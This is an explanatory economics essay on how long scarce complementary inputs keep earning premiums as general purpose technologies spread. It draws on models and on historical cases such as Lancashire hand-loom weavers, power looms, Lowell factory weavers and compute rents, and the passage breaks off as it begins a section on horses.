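# How long bottleneck inputs stay scarce after a general purpose technology spreads

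## What is a bottleneck input, and why does it earn a premium?

A bottleneck input is something that a production process needs and that suppliers cannot quickly provide more of, so its scarcity holds back everything that depends on it. Such inputs often appear when a new technology makes one stage of production cheap and the next stage cannot keep up. In the British cotton industry, spinning machines produced huge amounts of cheap yarn from the 1770s, but weavers still worked by hand and there were too few of them. According to Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, a Manchester weaver and a building labourer earned about the same in 1768, but from the late 1790s the weaver earned more for about twenty years. Allen calls the gap between the two wages the "rent" on a scarce skill. The gap closed when weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s.

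Artificial intelligence could produce shortages of the same sort, because cheap machine reasoning needs chips, memory, electricity, and people with rare skills. The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks are the source of scarcity and therefore earn high returns. How long those returns last affects who becomes rich, and possibly who gains power over everyone else. Earlier technologies offer the best available evidence on how long they last.

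### General purpose technologies and what they need

A general purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples, whereas spinning machinery on its own served one industry. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed this three-part test, and Jovanovic and Rousseau applied it to electricity and information technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). They concede that most technologies pass each part to some extent, so the label marks a difference of degree.

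They date the start of an era to when the technology reaches a one percent share in the median industry (of horsepower for electricity, of the capital stock for computing), and the end to when the adoption curve goes flat. By that rule, American electrification ran from 1894 to about 1929, while the computing era began in 1971 and was still going when they wrote. Thirty-five years is long enough for one shortage to end and a different one to start.

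A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input becomes cheaper or more plentiful. The English economist Alfred Marshall gave the example of hops and malt in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Brewers need both for ale, so their demand for hops comes from the public's demand for ale. If malt became nearly free, brewers would want to make more ale and would bid against each other for hops.

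A bottleneck input is a complement whose limited supply holds back the output of the whole system. Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, also count components that hold the system back because they are not good enough, but premiums have mostly to do with short supply. A complement is a bottleneck only briefly if producers can quickly supply more of it. If hop farmers can plant more next spring, for example, a hop shortage limits beer production for a season or two at most. A related idea is the weak link, a necessary task that limits total output however good the other tasks become, which is central to the growth model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

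### How much the scarce input gains

How far the price of a complement rises depends heavily on how easily producers can do without it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when the ratio of the inputs' prices changes by one percent. At zero, producers cannot swap one input for the other. For example, a knife needs one blade and one handle, whatever either costs. At infinity, the two inputs are interchangeable. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2017), in *Economic Growth Lecture 12*, calls two inputs "gross complements" when the elasticity is below one and "gross substitutes" when it is above one.

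The arithmetic is worth doing once. Suppose an economy makes a single product from two inputs, A and B, which carry equal weight. With an elasticity of σ, the standard formula for output Y is:

Y = [½·A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1 and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean of the two inputs, Y = 2AB/(A + B). With one unit of each input, output is 1. If a new technology multiplies A by ten and leaves B unchanged, output rises only to 20/11, or about 1.82. While B stays at 1, output can't exceed 2, however large A becomes.

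If buyers compete, a unit of input earns its marginal product, the extra output per unit that a little more of it would add. For B this is ½·(Y/B)², which rises from 0.5 to 1.65. B earns over three times as much, even though B itself has not improved, because there is now so much more A to combine with it. A's marginal product meanwhile falls from 0.5 to about 0.017, a hundredth of B's.

| Elasticity | A | B | Output | Earnings per unit of B | B's share of income |
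|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.63 | 5.33 | 1.08 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |

When B also reaches 10, its marginal product returns to 0.5, because only the ratio of B to A matters here. If A doubles again, B must also double to keep its price from rising, and a general purpose technology by definition keeps improving. A shortage can therefore persist even while suppliers of the scarce input expand quickly.

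With an elasticity of 2, where producers can easily substitute one input for the other, the same increase in A raises output to 4.33 and cuts B's share of income to 24 percent. Earnings per unit of B still more than double, from 0.50 to 1.04. B is therefore a complement in the sense defined above, because more A made it more valuable. Acemoglu would call A and B gross substitutes, because his labels depend on shares of income rather than the price per unit.

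An elasticity of 0.5 is in line with a 2025 estimate by Young, cited by Jones and Tonetti, of about 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. Those are very broad categories, so the estimate tells us little about a particular pair such as AI chips and electricity. The elasticity also depends on how much time people have to adapt. Jones and Tonetti point out that once firms can move tasks from workers to machines, the simple formula no longer gives the true elasticity between capital and labour. Weaving needed weavers in the short run, but inventors found another way to do it when they had a couple of decades and a strong reason to try.

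### High prices, premiums and shares of income

A premium is what an input earns above the cost of supplying it or, for workers, above the pay of comparable workers. If a unit of B costs 0.5 to supply, it sells for 1.65 at the height of the shortage, and 1.15 of that is premium.

A high price does not by itself prove that an input earns a premium. In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall imagines meteoric stones, harder than diamonds, that can cut any material and would transform many industries. If the stones were scattered over public land, people would hunt for them until the likely find just repaid the labour and capital used in the search. The stones might be extremely expensive, but in the long run they would earn no premium, because their price would only cover the cost of getting them.

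Marshall also noticed that a manufacturer who buys a scarce stone at the going price expects only normal interest on the money, because the premium has gone to whoever owned the stone when it became scarce. A company's accounts may therefore show ordinary profits even if it uses inputs with very large premiums, which it paid to somebody else.

A good's premium is measured against its cost, and a worker's is measured against the wage of a comparison group. That comparison group is often the weakest part of a historical estimate. A weaver had to learn a trade, so part of any gap over a labourer's wage could be compensation for learning it. Allen's comparison is fairly convincing because the two occupations earned about the same in 1768, so training alone can hardly explain a gap that opened thirty years later.

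A premium is also different from a share of income. The two can move in opposite directions, and an input with a tiny share of income can earn an enormous premium. Marshall asked when a shortage of one input would raise its price steeply, using plasterers in the building trade as his example. Their wages rise steeply when builders cannot find a decent substitute for them, and more so if people will pay a good deal more for a house before giving it up. The effect is stronger again if bricklayers and other workers have nowhere else to go and accept lower pay, because that leaves more money for the plasterers. Plasterers also benefit because their wages are a small part of what a house costs. A 50 percent raise hardly changes the price of the house, so hardly anyone stops building. A builder will offer plasterers at most the price of the house minus the cost of everything else that goes into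 it.

In the last step of the two-input example, by contrast, there are ten units of B. Their owners together earn 5, about three times what they earned at the height of the shortage, but the premium is zero, so their returns are ordinary.

Income shares are poor evidence on premiums. Jones shows that information technology's share of value added has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, even as computers spread everywhere, because their prices fell so fast. That share covers computing as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether programmers or chip designers earned a premium in a given year, or for how long.

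### Slow capacity and sole-supplier control

Marshall varied the story of the stones to separate the reasons for scarcity. In one version, the stones never wear out, they all fall in one place and are picked up at once, and nobody will ever find another. Their owners collect a surplus that depends only on how many stones there are and how badly people want them, which Marshall calls rent in the strictest sense. In the opposite version, the stones are brittle, but anyone can quickly get more from an inexhaustible store at a steady cost, so the price stays close to that cost whatever happens to demand.

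Most of the inputs that matter to a new technology fall between these extremes. People can build more factories, power plants or machines and train more specialists, but not quickly. Marshall wrote that earnings from such inputs may differ from their cost for a while, and that the adjustment might take a long time. He called these temporary earnings quasi-rent. The inputs are scarce because capacity grows slowly, and their high price gives people a reason to add more.

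Under sole-supplier control, one owner's patent, standard, network or legal right keeps the input scarce, and the time it takes to build more has little to do with it. A high price still attracts rivals, but they cannot enter the market. Carliss Baldwin makes a similar distinction in *Design rules, volume 2*, a study of how technology shapes organizations. Baldwin uses "strategic bottlenecks" for components that are essential, unique and owned by somebody, and argues that their owners split the surplus value that a technical system creates. "Flow production" bottlenecks are slow points in a series of production steps, and a firm can profit by finding and fixing them. They do not match slow capacity exactly, because a flow bottleneck may sit inside one company's process while slow capacity can affect a whole industry.

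A single owner does not by itself show which kind of scarcity is at work. Marshall imagined all the stones in the hands of "a single authority" that did not restrict their use and worked each one as hard as was profitable. The price would be the same as if many competing owners held the stones, because natural scarcity alone would set it. The extra damage comes when the owner holds back supply or keeps others out. When only one firm makes something, the useful test is whether a rival with enough money and patience could supply the same thing. If it could, the premium should last about as long as building or training takes. If it could not, the premium can last as long as the right that protects it, or until somebody finds a way around that right.

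Temporary scarcity can also become lasting. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that bottlenecks first arise as technical problems. Once someone solves the problem, the solution, together with property rights, can bring in a stream of rents. A firm that earns a premium only because it was early may use the years of shortage to secure a patent or a standard, and the premium then lasts. This is probably the main reason to be careful about assuming that future shortages will be as short as past ones.

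### Measuring how long a premium lasts

The half-life of a premium is the time it takes to fall by half. In the two-input example, with A fixed at 10, the premium on B halves when B has grown from 1 to about 3.6. If the supply of B grows 20 percent a year, that takes seven years, and the premium disappears in under thirteen. Both take longer if A also grows, and if A grows as fast as B, the premium never halves.

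The term "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, where each halving takes as long as the one before. Premiums don't fall that regularly. In the example, the first halving takes seven years and the second takes less than three. Real premiums also build up over some years before they fall, so a half-life counted from when the premium first appears can be much longer than one counted from its peak. Any figure therefore needs to be given with its starting point. "Half" here means half of the peak.

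For each historical shortage, how many years after the premium appeared did it fall by half, and what caused the fall?

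## How does a scarce input lose its premium, and what sets the speed?

A premium shrinks when suppliers provide more of the scarce input or buyers need less of it. Existing suppliers can build capacity or train people, and rivals can enter the market. Inventors can find a way to do without the input, and demand for the final product can weaken. Several of these often happen together, so it is hard to tell afterwards what ended a particular shortage.

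### More capacity and new rivals

A high premium gives existing suppliers the money to expand, but expanding can reduce their total surplus. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year at $50 above cost. If selling 120 units would lower the premium to $35, the firm's surplus would fall from $5,000 to $4,200. A newcomer has no existing sales to protect, so it would gain $700 by selling those 20 extra units. When only a few firms make an input, the premium may therefore last until an outsider enters, or until the existing firms expect one and expand first.

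When the scarce input is skilled people, universities can enter as new suppliers. Mississippi State University suspended its petroleum engineering degree in 1995 and brought it back in 2014, after several years of very high starting pay (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn 2018, *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*). The university expected 25 students in fall 2015 and got 67.

Occupations can also slow entry by raising their requirements. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, noticed that many American occupations with persistently tight labour markets had done so or were considering it. New pharmacists, for example, now need a doctorate. The longer training may be justified, but it delays the response to any future shortage.

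### Weaker demand

Buyers cut back when an input gets expensive. American grocery stores opened pharmacies and existing pharmacies extended their hours, which led to a shortage of pharmacists. Barnow and colleagues report that as wages rose and posts became harder to fill, employers wanted fewer pharmacists. Such cutbacks limit a premium more than they end it, because buyers come back if the price falls.

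Demand for an input can also collapse for reasons unrelated to its price. When oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and early 2015, oil companies needed fewer engineers. A premium can vanish this way even if supply never caught up with the earlier demand, and it can return just as quickly.

### Why invention aims at the costly input

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a high price would push inventors to look for a substitute. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs, so even if wages double, a machine that saves a thousand dollars of labour is worth no more than one that saves a thousand dollars of coal.

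The economic historian Rosenberg argues in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) that firms always want to cut costs but cannot search everywhere at once, so their engineers start from the plant they have and work on whatever most obviously limits it. One of his examples is the tougher cutting steel that Frederick Taylor showed in Paris in 1900. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of about 20 for heavy cuts. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned nearly every other part of them. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called a lagging part of a growing technical system a "reverse salient", after the military term for a stretch of front line that has fallen behind the advance.

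Strikes focus attention in the same way. When boilermakers at William Fairbairn's Manchester works went on strike, he set out to replace them and patented a riveting machine in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets with it in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed by hand in a twelve-hour day, about a sixteenth of the labour per rivet.

In Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, profit determines which inputs inventors try to make more productive. Inventions for a scarce input are attractive because the goods it makes are expensive, but their market is small because there are few units of the input to use them with. The price effect is larger than the market size effect when the elasticity of substitution between the scarce input and other inputs is below one. Invention therefore goes to the scarce input when its premium would otherwise be largest.

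We can't predict from this how long the invention will take. Rosenberg concedes that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and nearly all of his are problems that somebody solved. Batteries are a counterexample. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) dates the invention of the lithium-ion battery to 1973. Although the need for a better battery was obvious throughout, Toyota's Prius, the first commercially successful hybrid car, went on sale in 1997 with an older nickel-based battery and relied mainly on its petrol engine.

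### A simple model of the speed

The next model is an illustration that uses round numbers in place of estimates. Let p be the log premium, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the input's price to its cost. At p = 0 there is no premium, and at p = 0.2 the price is about 22 percent above cost. At a constant price, demand for the input grows at a yearly rate g. Each one percent rise in price cuts the quantity buyers want by e percent. Suppliers add capacity at a yearly rate of k·p, so they build faster when the premium is higher and stop when it reaches zero.

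The price adjusts until buyers want exactly what suppliers can provide. The growth in the quantity demanded, g − e·dp/dt, must therefore equal the growth in capacity, k·p. Rearranging gives:

dp/dt = (g − k·p)/e

The premium p stops changing when it reaches g/k. If it starts above or below that level, half of the gap closes every 0.69·e/k years.

| Demand growth g | Price elasticity e | Supply response k | Standing premium | Half-life of a gap |
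|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 0.7 years |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 1.7 years |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 65% | 6.9 years |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.7 years |

In the first row, suppliers respond quickly, and most of the premium would be gone within two years if demand stopped growing. Because demand keeps growing, the premium stays at 22 percent indefinitely. In the last row, suppliers respond just as quickly, but demand grows three times as fast and the premium stays at 82 percent. A premium can therefore last twenty years because demand is growing fast, even if the input is not hard to produce.

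The third row is less intuitive. When buyers can easily cut back, a sudden rise in demand raises the price less, but the smaller premium gives suppliers less reason to build, so the premium takes longer to fade.

The model probably overstates standing premiums when growth is easy to predict. It assumes that nobody builds without a premium, but suppliers who expect steady growth will often build for it at an ordinary return. So g should measure only the growth that suppliers did not plan for.

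Economists reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s, when Americans were worried about a shortage of engineers and scientists. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) describes a "dynamic shortage", in which demand keeps rising faster than the market can adjust. A companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), gives the mathematics. In this model, wages rise in proportion to the gap between the number of workers employers want and the number available. If demand rises steadily, wages always stay below the level that would fill every vacancy, and the shortage grows to a limit and stays there. If wages react faster, the shortage is smaller, but wages rise at the same rate in the long run.

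In the illustration above, by contrast, the price always clears the market and only the premium persists. When wages lag, as in Arrow's version, recorded pay understates how scarce the workers are, so a historical wage series may show a modest premium at the height of a severe shortage.

### Building delays and overshoot

In both models, supply starts responding at once, but a power station takes years to build and an engineering degree takes about four years. If capacity responds to the premium with a delay, suppliers keep building after the shortage has eased, and the premium can fall below its standing level.

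If the illustration includes a delay, the premium overshoots when the delay multiplied by k/e exceeds about 0.37, and the swings grow over time when that product exceeds about 1.57. With the slower suppliers in the second row of the table, a delay of eleven months is enough to cause overshoot, and one of about four years makes the swings grow. With the faster suppliers in the first row, the thresholds are about four months and nineteen months. The cycle gets worse when suppliers respond more strongly to old prices.

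Freeman (1976), in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, applied the cobweb model to the American engineering market from 1948 to 1972. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes the cycle. It starts when demand jumps, as it did when the US government set up NASA in 1958. New engineers take years to train, so pay rises and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. The high pay attracts extra students, and when they graduate, pay falls below its long-run level and talk of a glut begins. Enrolment drops, and four years later there are too few engineers again. These moves look like a cobweb when plotted between the supply and demand curves.

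Petroleum engineering seems to have gone from a shortage of graduates to a surplus recently. In 1997 its graduates started on about 2 percent more than chemical engineers, the next best paid, according to figures in Lynn and colleagues. By 2010 the gap was 32 percent. American universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015. In 2014, 95 percent of graduates found jobs in the industry, but only two-thirds did a year later.

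Part of that was the oil crash. But in JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* (2018), Lloyd Heinze, a professor who tracks enrolment, said universities were already on track to produce more graduates than even $100 oil could support. Enrolment peaked at 11,474 in fall 2014, when the oil price was already falling. It barely changed the next year, then dropped to 6,263 by fall 2017. By then, professors were predicting a new shortage. This is good evidence that training delays can cause overshoot, but petroleum engineering is a small field with unusually volatile demand, so the size of its swings may not carry over to other fields.

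The main objection to the cobweb model is that students who start a degree during a boom can see that thousands of others are doing the same. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen found that a model in which students partly look ahead fits American data reasonably well, and that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects. If students expect a glut, fewer of them enrol, and the glut is smaller. Petroleum enrolment fell two years after the oil price did, which suggests that this foresight has limits.

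Even without large swings, the adjustment is slow. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) estimates that the Canadian market for engineers and scientists takes about six to twelve years, including four years of training, to get within 80 percent of its new level after a permanent rise in research spending. The adjustment probably takes longer for researchers with doctorates because their training is longer. Immigration can shorten the wait. The National Academies put the delay at no more than a year where employers can bring in engineers on temporary visas, which makes swings in pay smaller.

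Physical capacity can overshoot demand too, as the repeated booms and gluts in memory chips show. Because factories last for decades, a glut can keep prices low for a long time.

### Where the scarcity goes next

Ending one shortage often exposes another. Once lathes could keep up with Taylor's steel, something else became the limit. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same pattern in electric cars as in spinning and weaving, with electronics and software improving so quickly that batteries became the bottleneck.

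They tested part of this on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. Industries whose suppliers improved at very uneven rates tended to improve more slowly themselves. Doubling the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points a year slower. A common cause could have affected both suppliers and customers, so they repeated the test using technological progress outside the United States and got very similar results. The study doesn't show who earned a premium from the lagging inputs or for how long.

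An invention can also raise a scarce input's premium without ending the shortage. This can happen when it makes the input more productive instead of replacing it, as Rosenberg's riveting machine replaced boilermakers. In the earlier two-input example, with ten units of A and one of B, each unit of B earned 1.65. Suppose an invention lets one unit of B do the work of 3.63 units. Output rises from 1.82 to 5.33, and earnings per unit of B rise to 3.9, because B is still the scarcer input and each unit produces more. Earnings keep rising until one unit of B does the work of ten. They then fall, returning to 1.65 when one unit does the work of a hundred.

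This result depends on buyers wanting all the extra output. If they want only a fixed amount, making B more productive immediately reduces the need for B.

### When would compute stop earning a premium?

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a good that automation makes ever cheaper, something in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. In the model, landowners gain from automation only if total spending on the automated good falls, because people bid for land with the money they save. If AI services become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, spending halves and land rents rise. If people buy twenty times as many, spending doubles and land rents fall.

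Song then adds compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, in two ways. In one version, producers combine a fixed stock of compute with the general resource, and the owners of the compute receive a constant share of what buyers spend on the output (35 percent in Song's simulation). As the technology improves, the same chips support more output, but people want only a fixed amount of it. Spending on the output therefore falls towards zero, and the rent on compute falls with it, from 64 to about 0.000004.

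In the other version, compute caps the total amount the system can produce, and people want more than that. The rent then persists however cheap everything else becomes, and in the simulation it rises from 446 to 607.

Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and the drafting, and writes that the proofs still needed a final manual check. The compute equations are short and follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions largely determine the results. Rent disappears in the first version because demand is fixed. If people spent the same total amount as prices fell, the owners' 35 percent would be worth as much as before, with the same stock of chips. Rent lasts in the second version because Song assumes that the limit keeps binding. Nobody in the model can build more chips.

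The model suggests two things to check, though it is not a forecast. The first is whether better software and chip designs increase the capacity of existing chips faster than demand for it grows. The second is whether total spending on AI output rises or falls as that output gets cheaper.

Song also works out who gets access to whatever remains scarce. The share of the fixed good each person uses is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of ownership of that good. Suppose the weights are equal and Ann and Ben are the only two people. Ann has 70 percent of the purchasing power and 30 percent of the land, and Ben has the reverse, so each uses half of the land. If a reform splits ownership of the land equally, Ann's share of use rises to 60 percent and Ben's falls to 40. Equalizing one kind of wealth can therefore make access less equal if its unequal distribution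 had been offsetting inequality in another kind. When the same people own most of both, the reform makes access more equal.

In Song's model, owning compute affects a person's access through their purchasing power, and only to the extent that compute earns rent. In the simulations, owning a larger share of the compute barely changes a person's access when the rent vanishes, but changes it substantially when the throughput limit binds. Song notes that even when the rent is zero, owners might still exclude others, control data or gain political influence, which the model leaves out.

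## Which inputs stayed scarce as textiles and farming were mechanized?

The clearest case of an input that stayed scarce is the skill of Lancashire's hand-loom weavers, which earned a premium for about twenty years before machines took over their work. Factory weavers in America and horses on American farms also became more useful as machines spread, but neither seems to have earned a lasting premium.

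### What hand-loom weavers earned

Most cotton weavers worked at home. A merchant, called a manufacturer, supplied them with yarn and paid them for each finished piece of cloth. Allen uses this arrangement to work out a weaver's income. Whatever remained of the sale price, after paying for the yarn and the manufacturer's own costs and income, must have gone to the weaver:

weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces per week

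He applies this mainly to printer's cloth, a medium-grade fabric sold in pieces 29 yards long. He assumes that a good weaver worked 47.5 hours a week and sent the shuttle across the loom 100 times a minute. Setting up the loom and mending broken threads took 35 percent of the time, so the weaver averaged 65 crossings, or "picks", a minute. At that rate a weaver made about 106 pieces a year.

Between 1800 and 1814 a piece of cloth sold for 279 pence on average, and the yarn cost about 189, which left 90 pence for the weaver and the manufacturer together. Allen calculates that the price would have been 249 pence if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, so the premium was 30 pence a piece, or about 63 pence a week. On these figures, a weaver would have earned one and a half times a labourer's wage even if the manufacturer had taken nothing. Since manufacturers did take something,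 the true ratio was higher. Allen puts it at two to three times in the best years.

Weavers of coarse cloth were already earning well around 1780, at the start of the cotton boom, but by the late 1780s they were back near a labourer's pay. The long premium over labourers' pay began in the late 1790s. Contemporary estimates of weekly earnings also show the later boom, but they have pay rising through most of the 1770s and 1780s too. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, also describes unprecedented pay for weavers in the peace before 1793. So many farm labourers became weavers that farmers had to raise wages to find workers.

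This migration may explain why the premium on coarse cloth lasted less than ten years. It also makes the later premium harder to explain, because the trade was open to newcomers. The number of weavers in Britain reached nearly 250,000 between 1810 and 1820, and Allen estimates that one British man in ten wove cotton. Pay most likely stayed high anyway because spinning mills kept producing more cheap yarn. That would make the later premium a standing one, as in the model in the previous section.

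### High pay made a slow machine profitable

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with no knowledge of machinery, had the idea for a power loom in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on it but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport began work on a power loom in 1795 and patented a better one in 1803, but it averaged only 35 picks a minute, about half the speed of a good hand weaver.

Horrocks's loom had some advantages that made up for its low speed. It ran in a factory for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, also patented in 1803, coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom. Before that, weavers had to stop work to paste the threads themselves. With the machine, one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

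Allen argues that these advantages would not have been enough if hand weavers had been cheap. To test this, he calculates the return on a mill with 100 power looms over ten years, using average prices from 1800 to 1814. Such a mill cost about £4,500, including £750 for a steam engine. James Watt's patent had protected the best engine design until 1800. Investors at the time expected a return of 10 to 15 percent.

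With dressing machines, the mill reaches that return at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the speed at which Horrocks's loom entered commercial use. At 30 picks the return is minus 11 percent. Allen then repeats the calculation with cloth at 249 pence, the price if weavers had earned a labourer's wage. At that price the loom has to reach about 64 picks a minute, or about 80 without dressing machines.

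| Year | Loom | Effective picks a minute | Compared with a good hand weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Horrocks's loom | 35 | 54% |
| About 1820 | Improved versions of it | 65 | 100% |
| 1822 | Richard Roberts's loom | 76 | 117% |
| 1836 | Looms with a new shuttle action | 100 | 154% |
| 1842 | Kenworthy and Bullough's loom | 130 | 200% |
| 1860 | Later improvements | 200 | 308% |

High wages therefore brought the power loom into use at least fifteen years earlier than lower wages would have. The gap might have been much longer, because manufacturers learned to speed up the loom partly by using it. Without commercial sales, somebody would have had to pay for all those improvements in advance.

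Allen even suggests that the power loom might never have been invented without the golden age. His own figures cast some doubt on this, because Cartwright did most of his spending in the late 1780s, when the weavers in Allen's series earned about as much as labourers. High pay for weavers can't have been Cartwright's main motive, though he may have expected cheap yarn to create a shortage of weavers. Horrocks, by contrast, began just before pay surged and continued through the surge.

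Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with minor changes, and machine-spun linen yarn was available from 1825. Yet in the 1840s, after power looms had driven British hand weavers out of cotton, Irish weavers in Ulster still made linen by hand for about a shilling a day. Then famine and emigration cut the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers started buying power looms.

This is good evidence that cheap labour delays the adoption of a machine, but weaker evidence about invention, since the loom already existed. The looms were also getting faster in those years, so some Ulster manufacturers would probably have switched even at the old wages.

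### What ended the weavers' premium?

Weavers' pay began to fall after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, and their premium disappeared within a few years. The power loom doesn't explain this timing very well, because only a few firms had installed power looms in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and those looms were no faster than a hand weaver until about 1820.

Peace may have played a part, since Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815 and returning soldiers would have added to the supply of workers. The war is a less convincing explanation for the premium itself, because army recruitment would have made building labourers scarce too, raising their pay along with the weavers'. Weavers' earnings also fell for a while when war resumed in 1803 after a short peace.

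The evidence fits two stages best. First, the supply of weavers caught up with the supply of yarn, perhaps helped by the peace, and the premium disappeared. Then, in the 1820s, power looms became faster than hand weavers, the price of cloth fell, and hand weavers' pay collapsed. The first stage is partly guesswork, because nobody has good data on how many people entered the trade each year and why.

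Hand weavers' pay kept falling after it reached a labourer's wage, and by the middle of the century building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) also describes wages that stayed low for decades. One reason, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out, is that weavers had few other options. Their skill was useful in only one trade, and fewer, lower-paid factory workers now did that work.

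The collapse probably came later for weavers of fine cloth, because the first power looms could make only coarse calico and inventors took several decades to extend them to medium and then finer cloth. Allen's calculations cover one coarse cloth and one medium cloth, so his twenty years may be too short for the most skilled weavers and too long for those who made only the coarsest cloth.

### Factory weavers learned a new skill but earned little extra

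Power looms needed skilled people too, because a weaver who was slow to notice an empty shuttle or a broken thread might spoil the cloth. The best evidence of this skill's value comes from the United States, where a weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one a century earlier and ran seven or eight looms instead of one.

In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) tried to separate the weavers' contribution from that of the machines. He used payroll records from one weaving room of the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts. The room had 144 looms throughout the period from 1835 to 1855, but the average number of looms each weaver tended rose from 1.8 to 3.4. Each loom still produced just under four yards an hour, and output per weaver grew 2.9 percent a year.

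Better machines explain little of this growth. The company kept the same looms until 1867, and Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of the yearly growth to inventions and similar changes. Another 0.1 points came from using more machines because wages had risen relative to the cost of capital. He attributes the remaining 2.5 points, approximately, to learning. After he accounted for each weaver's experience and number of looms, about 0.01 percent of growth a year remained unexplained.

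The weavers' learning is easiest to see in 1842, when the Lowell mills moved them from two looms to three during a depression. The weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. After about a year and a half, the weavers could run three looms at the old speed. Bessen treats the output lost in the meantime, roughly 15 percent of a year's production per loom, as the cost of training.

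The timing of weavers' gains in output suggests that extra effort achieved little until they had the skill to use it. Some historians have described the change as exploitation, with weavers producing more only because the mills drove them harder. Bessen replies that weavers had the strongest reason to work hard in June and July of 1842, when they had three looms and still received the old rate for each piece. The mills then cut the rate, and by January 1843 it was 28 percent lower than in early 1842. If effort explained the gains, output per weaver should have peaked in the summer of 1842, but it improved in early 1844, once weavers had more experience. Bessen accepts that they may have worked harder as well.

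At first, weavers' pay rose much less than their output. Between 1835 and 1855, output per hour rose by more than three quarters, but hourly pay rose only 9.6 percent. The wages of unskilled men, a plausible comparison group, rose about 23 percent over the same period. The comparison is imperfect because most weavers were women and the mills were hiring from a different population by the end, but there is no sign that weavers earned a premium.

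Weavers' wages barely moved between 1830 and 1860 but had more than doubled by 1900, according to Past Speaks' *Does the historical record suggests that today’s wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015), a blog post about a later book by Bessen. Unskilled wages also rose, by a factor of 2.3 over the century, so much of the weavers' increase probably reflected a general rise in pay.

Weaving skill was useful but earned little, partly because the mills could train more weavers. New weavers became competent within months, and the mills bore much of the cost through lost output. The mills lacked workers who stayed long enough to make the training worthwhile. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, finds that three looms per weaver would have been unprofitable before 1842, while most weavers were still farm girls who worked in Lowell for a short time. The mills then hired more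 local residents, many of them Irish and some illiterate, who learned more slowly but stayed longer.

Mill owners did not keep the gains either. Bessen estimates that capital's share of output fell from 42 percent in 1835 to 38 percent in 1855. Cloth prices had fallen a good deal relative to wages, so most of the benefit probably went to people who bought cloth.

Bessen attributes a third to a half of the gain from technical change in American weaving over the whole century to workers' learning. The published version of his study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), also emphasizes better workers, who spent less time watching the looms. Weaving may not be typical, however. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2024) examines the older view that the move from artisan shops to factories reduced the skill that manufacturing required. Both views could be true of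 cotton, where factories made one skill worthless and slowly taught workers a different one.

### Did horses ever earn a premium?

Horses are a useful comparison because breeders can raise more of them and their premium can be measured directly. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt to age three. They jokingly call the ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to its replacement cost. When Dobbin's q is above one, a horse earns a premium and breeders have a reason to raise more.

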